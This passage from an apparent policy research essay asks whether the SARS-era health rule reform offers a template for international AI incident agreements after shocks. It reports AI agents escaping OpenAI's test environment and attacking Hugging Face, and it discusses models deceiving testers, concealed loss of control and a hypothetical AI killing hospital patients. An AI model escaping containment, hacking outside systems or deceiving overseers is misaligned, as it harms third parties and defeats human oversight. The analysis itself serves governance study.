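The outbreaks in Peru and Surat fit Birkland's theory less well, because both were sudden and did concentrated harm but led only to a mandate. His comparison of earthquakes and hurricanes suggests why. In the United States, scientists and engineers had long campaigned together for earthquake policy and could use each new earthquake as an argument, while hurricane policy had no comparable group of advocates. WHO had no team working on new Regulations at the time of either outbreak, in 1991 and 1994, and Heymann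 only began building one in late 1995.

### Which explanations survive

The size of an outbreak's economic losses is a poor explanation for how strong the resulting rules were. If larger losses led to stronger rules, COVID-19 would have produced the strongest of all, and Peru would have had more influence than it did. The idea that losses matter only when they fall on influential countries explains the weak response to cholera, plague and Ebola, but not the response to COVID-19, which hit the most influential countries hard. Losses in rich countries may be necessary for major reform, but they are clearly not sufficient.

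Damage to China's reputation has a similar problem as an explanation. China concealed information in both 2003 and 2019, but the first episode led to cooperation and the second fed a quarrel. Shame probably works only if the accused government can admit a mistake without too much political harm. China's new leaders could do so in 2003 by blaming a minister. In 2020, an admission would have given a rival an argument against China while the pandemic was still killing people, and the American government had its own reasons for wanting to blame China.

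Fear of avian influenza still looks like a supporting cause at most. The comparison provides almost no evidence about bioterrorism, because none of the nine outbreaks was an attack.

Preparation by WHO's staff is the explanation that best fits the comparison. SARS is the only outbreak in the table that occurred when workable proposals already existed, and the only one that led to a full revision. Containment probably helped too, but Kikwit and Hong Kong show that stopping an outbreak doesn't by itself lead to new law. Preparation wasn't enough by itself either, since WHO's staff had been preparing for years before 2003 without result.

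The subject of the negotiations may matter as much as any feature of the outbreak. In 2005 governments mostly promised to tell one another about danger, which requires little of them in a normal year and benefits everyone. After COVID-19 they had to divide vaccines, money and control over genetic data, so one country's gain was often another's loss. Even a well-prepared Secretariat and friendly relations between the United States and China might not have produced a quick agreement on how to divide them.

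Nine cases are too few to separate these possibilities. The table has eight features besides the legal result, and if each could only be present or absent, they could combine in 256 ways. The cases also aren't independent, because the 2005 reform changed the conditions for every later outbreak. In 2015, for example, another coronavirus, MERS, spread through hospitals in South Korea. The government at first withheld the hospitals' names, tourists stayed away, and health workers contained the outbreak within months. It resembled SARS in all these respects but led to no change in the Regulations, perhaps because 38 deaths in one country were too few or because the new rules already covered such an event.

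Comparing so few outbreaks can disprove a general claim more easily than it can prove one. A single pandemic that didn't lead to strong rules is enough to refute the idea that a sufficiently terrible shock will produce them. But there is only one full revision to explain, so anything peculiar to SARS, including the proposals already prepared, could be a cause or a coincidence. The argument that preparation mattered therefore depends mainly on the dated negotiating documents.

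## Arguments and models: which AI shocks would resemble SARS

SARS led to new rules in unusual circumstances, so anyone who expects an AI disaster to do the same needs to say which of those circumstances it would share. Such comparisons are common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and found that many of the lessons don't require the two technologies to be alike. A comparison can also show why a policy that worked once would fail now. SARS is probably most useful for this, because a coronavirus and an AI system have little in common except that both can cross borders.

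Six features of the 2003 outbreak may have helped break the deadlock. It did harm in many places but stopped well short of catastrophe, and it hit rich states as well as poor ones. A government had visibly failed to report it. Health services contained it within months, so delegates could negotiate calmly. WHO had reform proposals ready, and it was able to act on its own during the crisis. These features make a usable checklist for comparing AI shocks with SARS, even if some were not necessary for reform.

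### Four hypothetical shocks

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that a major crisis could move governments where ordinary diplomacy has stalled. Its examples include financial markets frozen by AI failures and a breakdown that shows people have less control over a model than they assumed. The table applies the checklist to these two examples, a cyberattack and a biological incident. The entries are judgments about hypothetical events.

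| Feature of 2003 | Cyberattack that spreads across borders | Concealed loss of control at one developer | AI-assisted biological incident | Market or infrastructure failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide but bounded harm | Likely | Only if the system reaches outside victims | Uncertain, since an epidemic may not stop | Likely |
| Rich states hit | Yes | Probably | Possibly | Yes |
| Visible failure to report | Possible | Yes, once somebody reveals it | Possible | Less likely, since everyone sees the failure |
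| Successful containment | Usually | Uncertain, especially if copies escape | Depends on the pathogen | Usually |
| Draft in hand | Partly, for incident reports | Partly, for incident reports | Yes, the Regulations themselves | Yes, in financial and safety rules |
| Body able to act | National cyber agencies | No international body with a right of access | WHO, without the United States | Central banks and regulators |

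A cyberattack most resembles SARS in how it spreads. It moves through connected networks, does much of its damage in rich countries, and ends when engineers repair the software or disconnect the machines. But a cyberattack has an attacker, and in 2005 delegates agreed on the revised International Health Regulations only after removing the article on deliberate releases, which raised the question of who had made a weapon. If investigators suspected a state of launching the cyberattack, governments would probably argue about retaliation before rules. They would negotiate more easily after an accident in which an AI agent broke into foreign systems without anyone ordering it to.

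A company that concealed a loss of control over its AI would be acting as China did with SARS, but the incident would be easier to hide. China could not hide SARS for long because infected people travelled, whereas a model that deceives its testers inside a company causes no visible harm outside it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than incidents that stay within their own systems. A concealed loss of control might therefore produce no shock, or only a leaked story after the incident had ended.

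The culprit would also be a company, which could not repair its reputation in treaty negotiations as China's government could after SARS. Its home government might treat the case as a domestic matter, or defend the company if it considers it important. Other governments would have a stronger complaint if officials had known about the incident and kept quiet.

The world is best prepared for an outbreak of a pathogen that AI helped to create. Under the 2005 Regulations, a government must report an unusual outbreak whatever its cause, so WHO could respond before anyone knew whether AI was involved. Because this response would not depend on AI's role, the outbreak might do little to advance rules on AI. Governments could tighten laboratory security and controls on synthetic DNA sales without adding rules for AI developers. If containment failed, the outbreak would be more like COVID-19, which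 produced much weaker agreement than SARS did.

A market crash caused by AI might also fail to produce international rules on AI. The first case study in the Chatham House paper is the financial crisis of 2007–08, in which governments intervened on a large scale. Finance ministries and central banks have money, legal powers and long experience of working together. After an AI-driven crash they would probably use familiar tools, such as trading halts and capital requirements, and could quickly reach an international agreement on bank regulation.

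The closest match to SARS combines these cases. In it, an AI agent accidentally does moderate damage in several rich countries, its developer keeps quiet for some weeks, and engineers then shut it down. Even this would reproduce only the features of the outbreak itself. Someone would also need to have prepared draft rules and a body able to act beforehand.

In a narrow sense, a draft exists even for the most ambitious kind of agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025) offers annotated treaty language for governments that want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans. It presents the text as an illustration, which real negotiators would rewrite and probably split into several agreements. WHO's proposals in 2003 also had a mandate from governments and a proposed date for the vote, neither of which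 researchers can supply.

A counterpart to WHO is even harder to find. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping promoted a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, through which China would work with countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). It could hardly do for American developers what WHO did for Hong Kong and Toronto unless the United States trusted it. Both countries belonged to WHO when it handled the SARS crisis in 2003, but at the UN Security Council in September 2026 the United States rejected international controls on AI while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

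### Where the analogy breaks down

No government wanted SARS, and a country lost nothing by getting rid of it. Some officials gained for a while by hiding the outbreak, but nobody profited from the virus itself. AI, by contrast, brings money and military power to the states and firms that lead in it. The Chatham House paper argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain the industry because it is home to many of the largest AI companies.

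An accident can even improve an AI developer's standing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face (Fortune, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, 2026). According to an article in Lawfare, OpenAI blamed its models' capability rather than its own negligence, so "the apology doubles as an advertisement". The article does not suggest that OpenAI staged the incident. A health ministry is unlikely to benefit in this way from disclosing an outbreak, however dangerous the virus.

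The cause of an AI disaster may also be in doubt. During SARS, laboratories identified a virus, and doctors everywhere could then look for it. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, describes a hypothetical AI system that runs intensive care equipment and kills several thousand patients because it has concluded that this would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update, while a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest, and some are debating whether doctors should have kept those patients alive.

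A campaigner invented the scenario to make the point, and investigators would find other incidents much easier to explain. But an AI developer facing lawsuits would have a few plausible alternative explanations and a reason to promote them, which is enough to create a dispute over causes.

The third difference is what governments would have to give up. The Regulations required reporting and surveillance, but did not require any state to surrender a source of power.

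An agreement to limit AI development would require much more. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO to cap the computing power that developers may use to train a model. Unless the signatories could switch off one another's chips, their main reason to comply would be to protect their reputations. That motive has limits, since even after SARS China would not agree that WHO teams could enter without its consent.

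Finke expects governments to want a way out as well, and suggests letting a state leave after four months' notice. Finke bases the figure on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement started to catch up, the signatories would have time to respond. The proposal is sensible, but if members could resume the race within four months, they would need constant reassurance for the treaty to last.

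Reassurance requires inspection. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared five international security arrangements, including those on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and concluded that verification is essential. They cite as a warning the Biological Weapons Convention, under which the Soviet programme went undetected. The United States rejected a proposed system of checks for the convention partly to protect companies' secrets, and AI developers have at least as many secrets to protect.

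The SARS analogy therefore supports agreements to report incidents much better than it supports limits on development. In both health and AI, a government that reports early gives others time to protect themselves while keeping most of its own freedom of action. The analogy is imperfect, however, because a report about an outbreak reveals little that a rival could use, whereas a full report on how a model broke out of its controls may reveal what the model can do and where its developer's security is weak. Governments would probably accept short notices more readily than detailed ones.

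Notification could also come too late. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that the current course of AI development will probably end in catastrophe. It recommends that governments build an "Off Switch" in advance, consisting of the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and use it once there is political will. If the paper is right about the danger, a system that only reports accidents would be inadequate. SARS can't settle whether it is right, because isolating patients was enough to end that outbreak.

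The years after 1945 are a closer precedent than SARS for limits on a strategic technology, though not an encouraging one. Hatz describes a short period in which great powers seriously discussed handing nuclear technology to an international body. The shock of Hiroshima opened that discussion but did not make American and Soviet interests compatible. The Soviet Union rejected the American proposal, the Baruch Plan, which it saw as a way to preserve the American lead. According to one of the works Hatz reviews, the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when both superpowers could destroy each other.

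### A model of the race

A formal argument points the same way. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first released in December 2025 and revised the following May, models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. The player that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Five quantities decide what each of them gets:

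- *V* is the value of a safe AGI.
- *π* is the probability that the AGI is safe. It rises with the time spent on safety research, at a diminishing rate.
- *D* is what a catastrophe would cost each player if the AGI is unsafe.
- *I* is the leader's cost of deployment.
- *S* is the share of the value that goes to the follower. Tan assumes that it is close to zero, because the winner would dominate the loser in every field.

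The leader can expect (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower SπV − (1 − π)D. A player deploys if leading is better than following. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, drops out of this comparison because the disaster would be global and waiting gives no protection from it. A player therefore deploys as soon as V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large the catastrophe would be.

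Suppose V is 30, I is 10 and D is 100, and there is an 80% chance that the AGI is safe, in which case the follower gets nothing. Leading is then worth 24 − 20 − 10, or −6, and following is worth −20. Each player prefers to lead, even though both expect a loss. Now suppose a warning shot convinces both players that D is 200. Leading falls to −26 and following to −40. Leading is still better by the same 14, so the race continues.

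Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values in which a player deploys at an expected loss. In this example, the region runs from 12.5 to 37.5 before the warning shot and from 12.5 to 62.5 after it.

A warning shot can even speed up the race if each player considers its rival careless, because the more such a player fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to lead. With D at 100, a player that trusts its own AGI at 80% but its rival's at only 60% expects −40 from following, and leading is better by 34. When D rises to 200, the advantage of leading grows to 54.

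These results depend on assumptions that may not hold, the first being that a catastrophe would harm the leader and the follower equally. If the harm were 100 to the leader and only 40 to the follower, the advantage of leading in the first example would shrink from 14 to 2. The risk of an accident that mainly threatened the deploying country would therefore discourage deployment. Tan leaves unequal harm for later research.

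Tan treats the warning shot as news about D, but it could equally lower the players' estimate of π, the chance that AGI is safe, which stays in the formula because an unsafe AGI earns its owner nothing. A loss of control at a leading developer would be news of this kind. If both players' estimate fell from 80% to 30%, the threshold would rise from 12.5 to about 33, and with V at 30 both would wait. The effect is weak when V is very large. With V at 1,000, the players would hold back only if they put the chance of safety below 1%.

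The most doubtful assumption is probably that the winner takes everything. If the follower got 30% of the value, both players in the example would prefer to wait. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, and nobody knows whether a lead that long would bring lasting dominance or only a year of profits.

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs deliberately. A regulator could require the leader to pay a deposit and forfeit it for deploying without a safety certificate. Only the leader would bear this cost, so it would not cancel out. Reaching the threshold that is best for both players together would require a deposit of twice D, which Tan admits nobody could pay if D is the loss from global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still help. Alternatively, a treaty could promise the loser part of the prize. In the example, a 40% share would be enough to reach the same threshold.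 Tan accepts that a warning shot would be useful if it led governments to adopt such measures.

The comparison between leading and following also leaves out the outcome a treaty is meant to secure, in which neither player deploys. Each would then get zero, which is better than −6 or −20. Throughout the suicide region, both players would gain from an agreement to wait if they could trust it, and a larger D widens that region. A warning shot could therefore increase demand for an agreement, though it would do nothing to stop a signatory from cheating. Inspections might prevent cheating, but Tan expects them to work best while both sides are far from AGI. Close to AGI, a player that learned its rival was about to deploy might rush to deploy an unsafe system first.

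Tan also discusses a more hopeful 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which stable cooperation becomes possible once the harm from an unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. A shock that raised the perceived harm could therefore lead both sides to hold back. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because the RAND players choose before the race begins and Tan's are already in it. In practice, the two models disagree about what a government expects its rival to do if it stops. That expectation can't be derived from an equation, and a shock might change it in either direction.

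Tan offers little evidence that real governments reason this way. The main evidence is that the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of catastrophe, but leaders who didn't believe the warnings would have done the same. The model also has no bearing on whether governments would tell one another about accidents, since a state can report one and stay in the race.

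### Would people see a warning?

Other writers expect more from a shock. CNAS calls the Hugging Face incident a warning shot and a chance to act before something worse happens. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026), Koh and Walton call for urgent international legal work in response to warnings from the heads of AI companies. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that people seldom act on a risk they merely know about. Its author ignored advice about an unhealthy diet until a blood test gave a bad result, and then changed habits almost at once. The example is persuasive about individuals, but someone who improves their own diet gets the benefit, whereas a government that slows its AI industry bears the losses alone and shares the benefit with its rivals.

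The sceptics reply that an event becomes a warning only when somebody interprets it as one. A commenter on the essay about hospital deaths quotes the writer Gwern, who calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". If an AI system tries to deceive people and fails, it will look clumsy, so its developer can call the attempt a minor bug and fix it. People may also take a near miss as proof that the safeguards work. The essay concludes that campaigners have to explain the danger beforehand, or the public won't recognise the event when it comes. Another commenter wants to study accidents as aviation investigators do, to learn how systems fail, which would be valuable even if no politician noticed.

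The limited evidence on public opinion supports both sides in part. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that experts' much-publicised warnings of human extinction increased public interest in regulating AI. An actual event may be more persuasive. In July and August 2026 the American research firm Engagious tested messages on focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show their reactions. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), warnings from the heads of AI companies were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In the second round the firm replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, and both groups came to find catastrophic risks plausible. Most participants had not previously heard of the incident.

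This small qualitative study was designed to find an effective message in favour of safety rules. The firm also changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not be the only reason participants found the danger believable. More surprisingly, participants in the first round, before the incident was added, already supported the six proposed measures, including compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe.

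The measures were also mostly domestic, and one was stronger controls on AI chip exports. A frightened public may support such controls as readily as a treaty, although they would do more to intensify the rivalry with China than to settle it. Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, but most of these men favoured a binding international agreement.

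A larger survey suggests that such agreements already have public support. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries about different kinds of AI rules. On average they preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. The preference for international rules was modest for AI in workplaces and policing and clearer for military AI, where governments are probably least willing to accept them. People who saw AI as a high risk favoured regulation more. This is consistent with the idea that a shock would raise support, but the survey didn't measure views before and after one.

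None of these studies covers the ministers and officials who would negotiate. Before SARS, the main obstacle was that officials were not paying attention, which a shock can change quickly. It is less clear that a shock would change the mind of a government that has paid attention and decided to race on AI.

### Proposals modelled on health law

The Chatham House paper observes that crises tend to activate existing mechanisms and seldom create new ones. It therefore recommends preparing treaty texts, networks of technical experts and diplomatic back-channels now. This advice fits both Kingdon's theory of policy windows and WHO's position when SARS arrived.

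The most detailed borrowing from the Regulations concerns the decision to raise an international alarm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, set out eight criteria that an official would work through in order. The official first asks whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether existing rules exclude the field, as they may for military uses. Three kinds of event then go straight to international escalation, even if nobody has yet been hurt:

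- An AI system helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system and allow a thief to run it.
- A developer loses control of a system.

Gomez and colleagues took this idea from the diseases that governments must report after a single case. For any other incident, the official checks whether it belongs to a pattern, whether it is spreading across borders, how severe the harm is and whether it can be reversed, and whether a near miss has exposed a weakness that others share. The result is an international response, an alert to other countries, or no action.

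Existing laws mostly cover AI incidents only after they cause harm. According to Gomez and colleagues, California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, counts the theft of model weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, and the EU's AI Act also requires actual harm in most cases. But a developer may see the theft and never learn what the thief did next. Gomez and Machado add in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that it may be too late to stop the damage by the time anyone confirms it. A health official would make the same mistake by waiting for deaths before reporting a new strain of influenza.

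When the team tested its criteria on ten real or alleged incidents, five would have led to an international response, two to an alert and three to no action. One of the three was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. The official in the exercise would have dropped it at the first step because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The proposal differs here from its model, the 2005 Regulations, which let officials report first and look for the cause later. A reporting system for AI incidents can't work quite like that, because governments would have to report every unexplained power cut. But for the most serious kinds of event, a reasonable suspicion that AI was involved could be enough.

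Other proposals specify deadlines and contacts. The EU's 2025 code of practice gives developers of general-purpose AI two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) would have every developer name a contact for a government agency and suggests 24-hour telephone lines. It cites American nuclear power plants, which must report incidents within one to 24 hours, depending on severity. The plan resembles the system of national contact points in the Regulations, but it would operate only within one country.

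A short policy memo, *Incident reporting*, covers the next step, in which governments would have 48 hours to send one another a summary of what failed, whether it was under control and how much damage it had done. The duty would apply to any incident that killed or seriously harmed more than one person or cost more than $200,000. SB 53, by contrast, sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Under the memo's rule, governments would notify one another about ordinary self-driving car crashes, and the important reports could get lost among them.

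Deadlines are of little use if nobody outside the company knows that an incident has happened. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers are usually the first to see a danger and have the least reason to report it. Governments had the same conflict of interest, and WHO got around it by using unofficial reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applies methods from disease surveillance to collections of reported AI incidents. This could reveal trends in harm visible outside the companies, but it won't find failures that never left the laboratory. To learn of those, governments would need inspectors, or employees who can speak without losing their jobs.

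Reformers would also have to decide what a country gets in return for reporting. The EU's code has a modest equivalent of the restraint that the 1969 Regulations promised, in its principle that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a company's lawyers, but a government that admitted to an accident in a national AI laboratory would want assurance that its rivals wouldn't respond with sanctions or sabotage, which is much harder to put in writing.

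## Observed responses to AI shocks in 2025 and 2026

Governments' responses to several alarming AI events are the closest we have to direct evidence on whether such events lead to agreements. Government interest in AI safety was already low when these events began. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, recalls that a British summit on AI safety in 2023 led to new safety institutes on several continents. By 2025 the British and American institutes had new names, and "action" had replaced "safety" in the name of that year's summit. Many attendees thought the summit was closer to a trade show.

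Chesterman also argues that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis", and points to the League of Nations, the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency. These examples include only crises that produced an institution, and most of the outbreaks compared with SARS produced none. Those crises also killed enormous numbers of people, whereas most of the alarm about AI in 2026 concerned what a system might do. Chesterman's own exception, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, may be a better guide to that kind of alarm. Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer because scientists had warned them, before most people had noticed any damage.

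### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at hacking. These organisations could use it to secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less certain gain in finding them.

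The strictest response to Mythos was a restriction that Anthropic, its maker, imposed because of what the model could do. It lasted about two months, until 9 June, when Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

According to Chesterman, worries about cybersecurity after the release were beginning to make governments more willing to set firm limits on uncontrollable AI. The evidence is a newspaper article of 4 June, "Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I.," by Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency. One article is weak evidence for a claim about governments in general, though Easterly knows the officials concerned better than most commentators do.

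*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that President Trump also discussed an official AI dialogue with President Xi in Beijing in May, but that they did not formalise it. The article mentions Mythos only as an example of a powerful American model. Mythos may have helped to put AI on the agenda, but the only evidence is that the meeting took place a month after the restricted release.

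### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach harmed an outside company. About 700 of the AI agents that had escaped OpenAI's test environment took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face reported the attack first. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports that OpenAI said about a week later, on 21 July, that its models were responsible.

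OpenAI published a fuller account on 26 August, calling the incident a "warning shot", as Muncaster (2026) reports in *OpenAI*. Its security staff had opened an incident on 5 July, apparently before the agents turned to Hugging Face, but had not understood what they were seeing. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the 2005 Regulations, which give a government 24 hours to report an event, counted from when it has assessed it. Under the same rule, OpenAI would not have had to report anything on 5 July.

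The clearest official response came from American states. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 4 August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach. They named the breach, so there is no doubt that it prompted their demand. But they were securing evidence about one company's past conduct, and the demand placed no duty on other developers.

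A broader step followed on 29 September, when Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Each company would strengthen its internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of its board read the results. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) critically sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories also accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law later.

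The outside auditor is the most substantial part of the accord, because developers have little reason to report on themselves, but the auditor's findings go to the company's own board. The breach was probably only one of several sources of pressure behind the accord. Rugaber and colleagues describe the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI, and they also mention local opposition to data centres.

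### The US-China incident channel

The main international step came the same month. On 20 September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept export controls on chips out of the discussion and that China did not immediately say whether it would accept. By 26 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents.

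The two governments published very little about either. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. But the Chinese State Council's English version, quoted beside the American one in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still uses "AI", as does Xinhua's state news report, *Urgent* (2026). The name hardly matters in practice, but the two governments still have a lot of drafting to do if they describe even a short agreement differently.

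The Hugging Face breach, which had become public two months earlier, could explain why the dialogue was announced in September, or why the Americans added an alert system. It cannot explain where the idea came from, because Trump and Xi had already discussed the dialogue in May. Lim and Kok connect the breach with more urgent calls for independent evaluations and common global standards, but they don't say that it led to the channel.

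Ordinary diplomacy is another possible explanation. At the same summit, the two governments agreed to work on crisis communications between their armed forces and extended a trade truce, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the results as an effort to make the relationship's stability more durable. A channel for AI incidents would fit that effort even if no AI system had broken into anything.

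The lack of an official link is weaker evidence here than it would be for SARS. The Assembly could name SARS in its May 2003 resolution because every delegate agreed it was a shared problem. American officials had good reason not to name an American company's failure in an agreement with China, even if it was on their minds.

The two responses took about the same time. The Assembly adopted its SARS resolutions 77 days after the global alert, and the US-China summit ended 66 days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach. All WHO members confirmed a date in 2003 for adopting binding rules and asked for specific changes to them, while the two governments in 2026 agreed to talk again and set up a line of communication. The outcomes differed mostly because the WHO rules were already being revised in 2003.

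Experts disagree about how useful the channel will be. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it needs no strategic trust, because it rests on vulnerabilities that both countries share. Named contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures could help each side find out what had happened before it assumed the worst. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, said the two countries could easily set it up but wondered whether they would use it. Previous direct lines have a poor record. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

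Harjani also noted that the arrangement left out private companies, which may be its largest practical gap. In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI knew about the breach before the public did, and a government can't warn others about an incident that no company has reported to it.

### Talks in Shenzhen and American resistance

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before their release and how to keep humans in control of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

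Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen that month, at a meeting they had arranged in September. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said afterwards they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but did not describe them. The Chinese account was that AI should stay "always under human control". Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

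This is a small gain by the before-and-after test used for the health negotiations. In May the two presidents had only an idea for a dialogue, and by the end of November they had the dialogue, a planned channel and a few spoken assurances. Spoken assurances can still influence behaviour, but each side can later remember them differently. In the health negotiations, the Secretariat's papers at least let other governments check what the negotiators had changed.

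American officials also tried to limit where the talks could lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The United States had asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

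These positions are compatible with the channel, since a government can exchange warnings with a rival while refusing any limit on its own companies. This is roughly what one would expect from the race model. The positions are harder to reconcile with "joint guardrails", unless the guardrails are voluntary or cover only military use.

The rivalry continued throughout. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying the output of American models, and China called the accusation groundless. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for slower development but also described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world. So even one of the most prominent advocates of a slowdown was not asking the United States to risk falling behind.

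### The cryptography warnings

The best-documented link between an AI event and a government response dates from December 2026. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, and they withheld their methods.

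On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) had already urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the passage in which the agency gave the companies' discoveries as a reason, and Anthropic confirms that the agency was referring to these discoveries. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that agencies in Britain and Australia and eight large technology companies also called for a faster switch.

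Here both sides name the cause, which no government did for the US-China channel. But the step was already planned. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that operators of these networks already faced an NSA deadline of 1 January. The new standards, which rest on different mathematics, also existed already. The discoveries made the move more urgent and prompted some new instructions. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods not approved for government use. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had expected to complete their own switch in several years, moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

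Of all the AI cases so far, this is the most like SARS in how preparation and shock worked together. Specialists had a solution and a timetable ready, and an alarming event made people hurry. Unlike the response to SARS, this solution didn't need a treaty, because a bank or ministry that replaces its encryption protects itself whatever its neighbours do.

The new measures were also mostly about encryption. The two companies promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop such attacks, but no government required them to. The US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, stressed cooperation between the companies and the government and reminded the companies of their promises in the White House accord. The accord may have had little to do with the companies' decision to report the weaknesses. They had found them "in recent months" and reported them promptly, so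 they may have told the government before signing.

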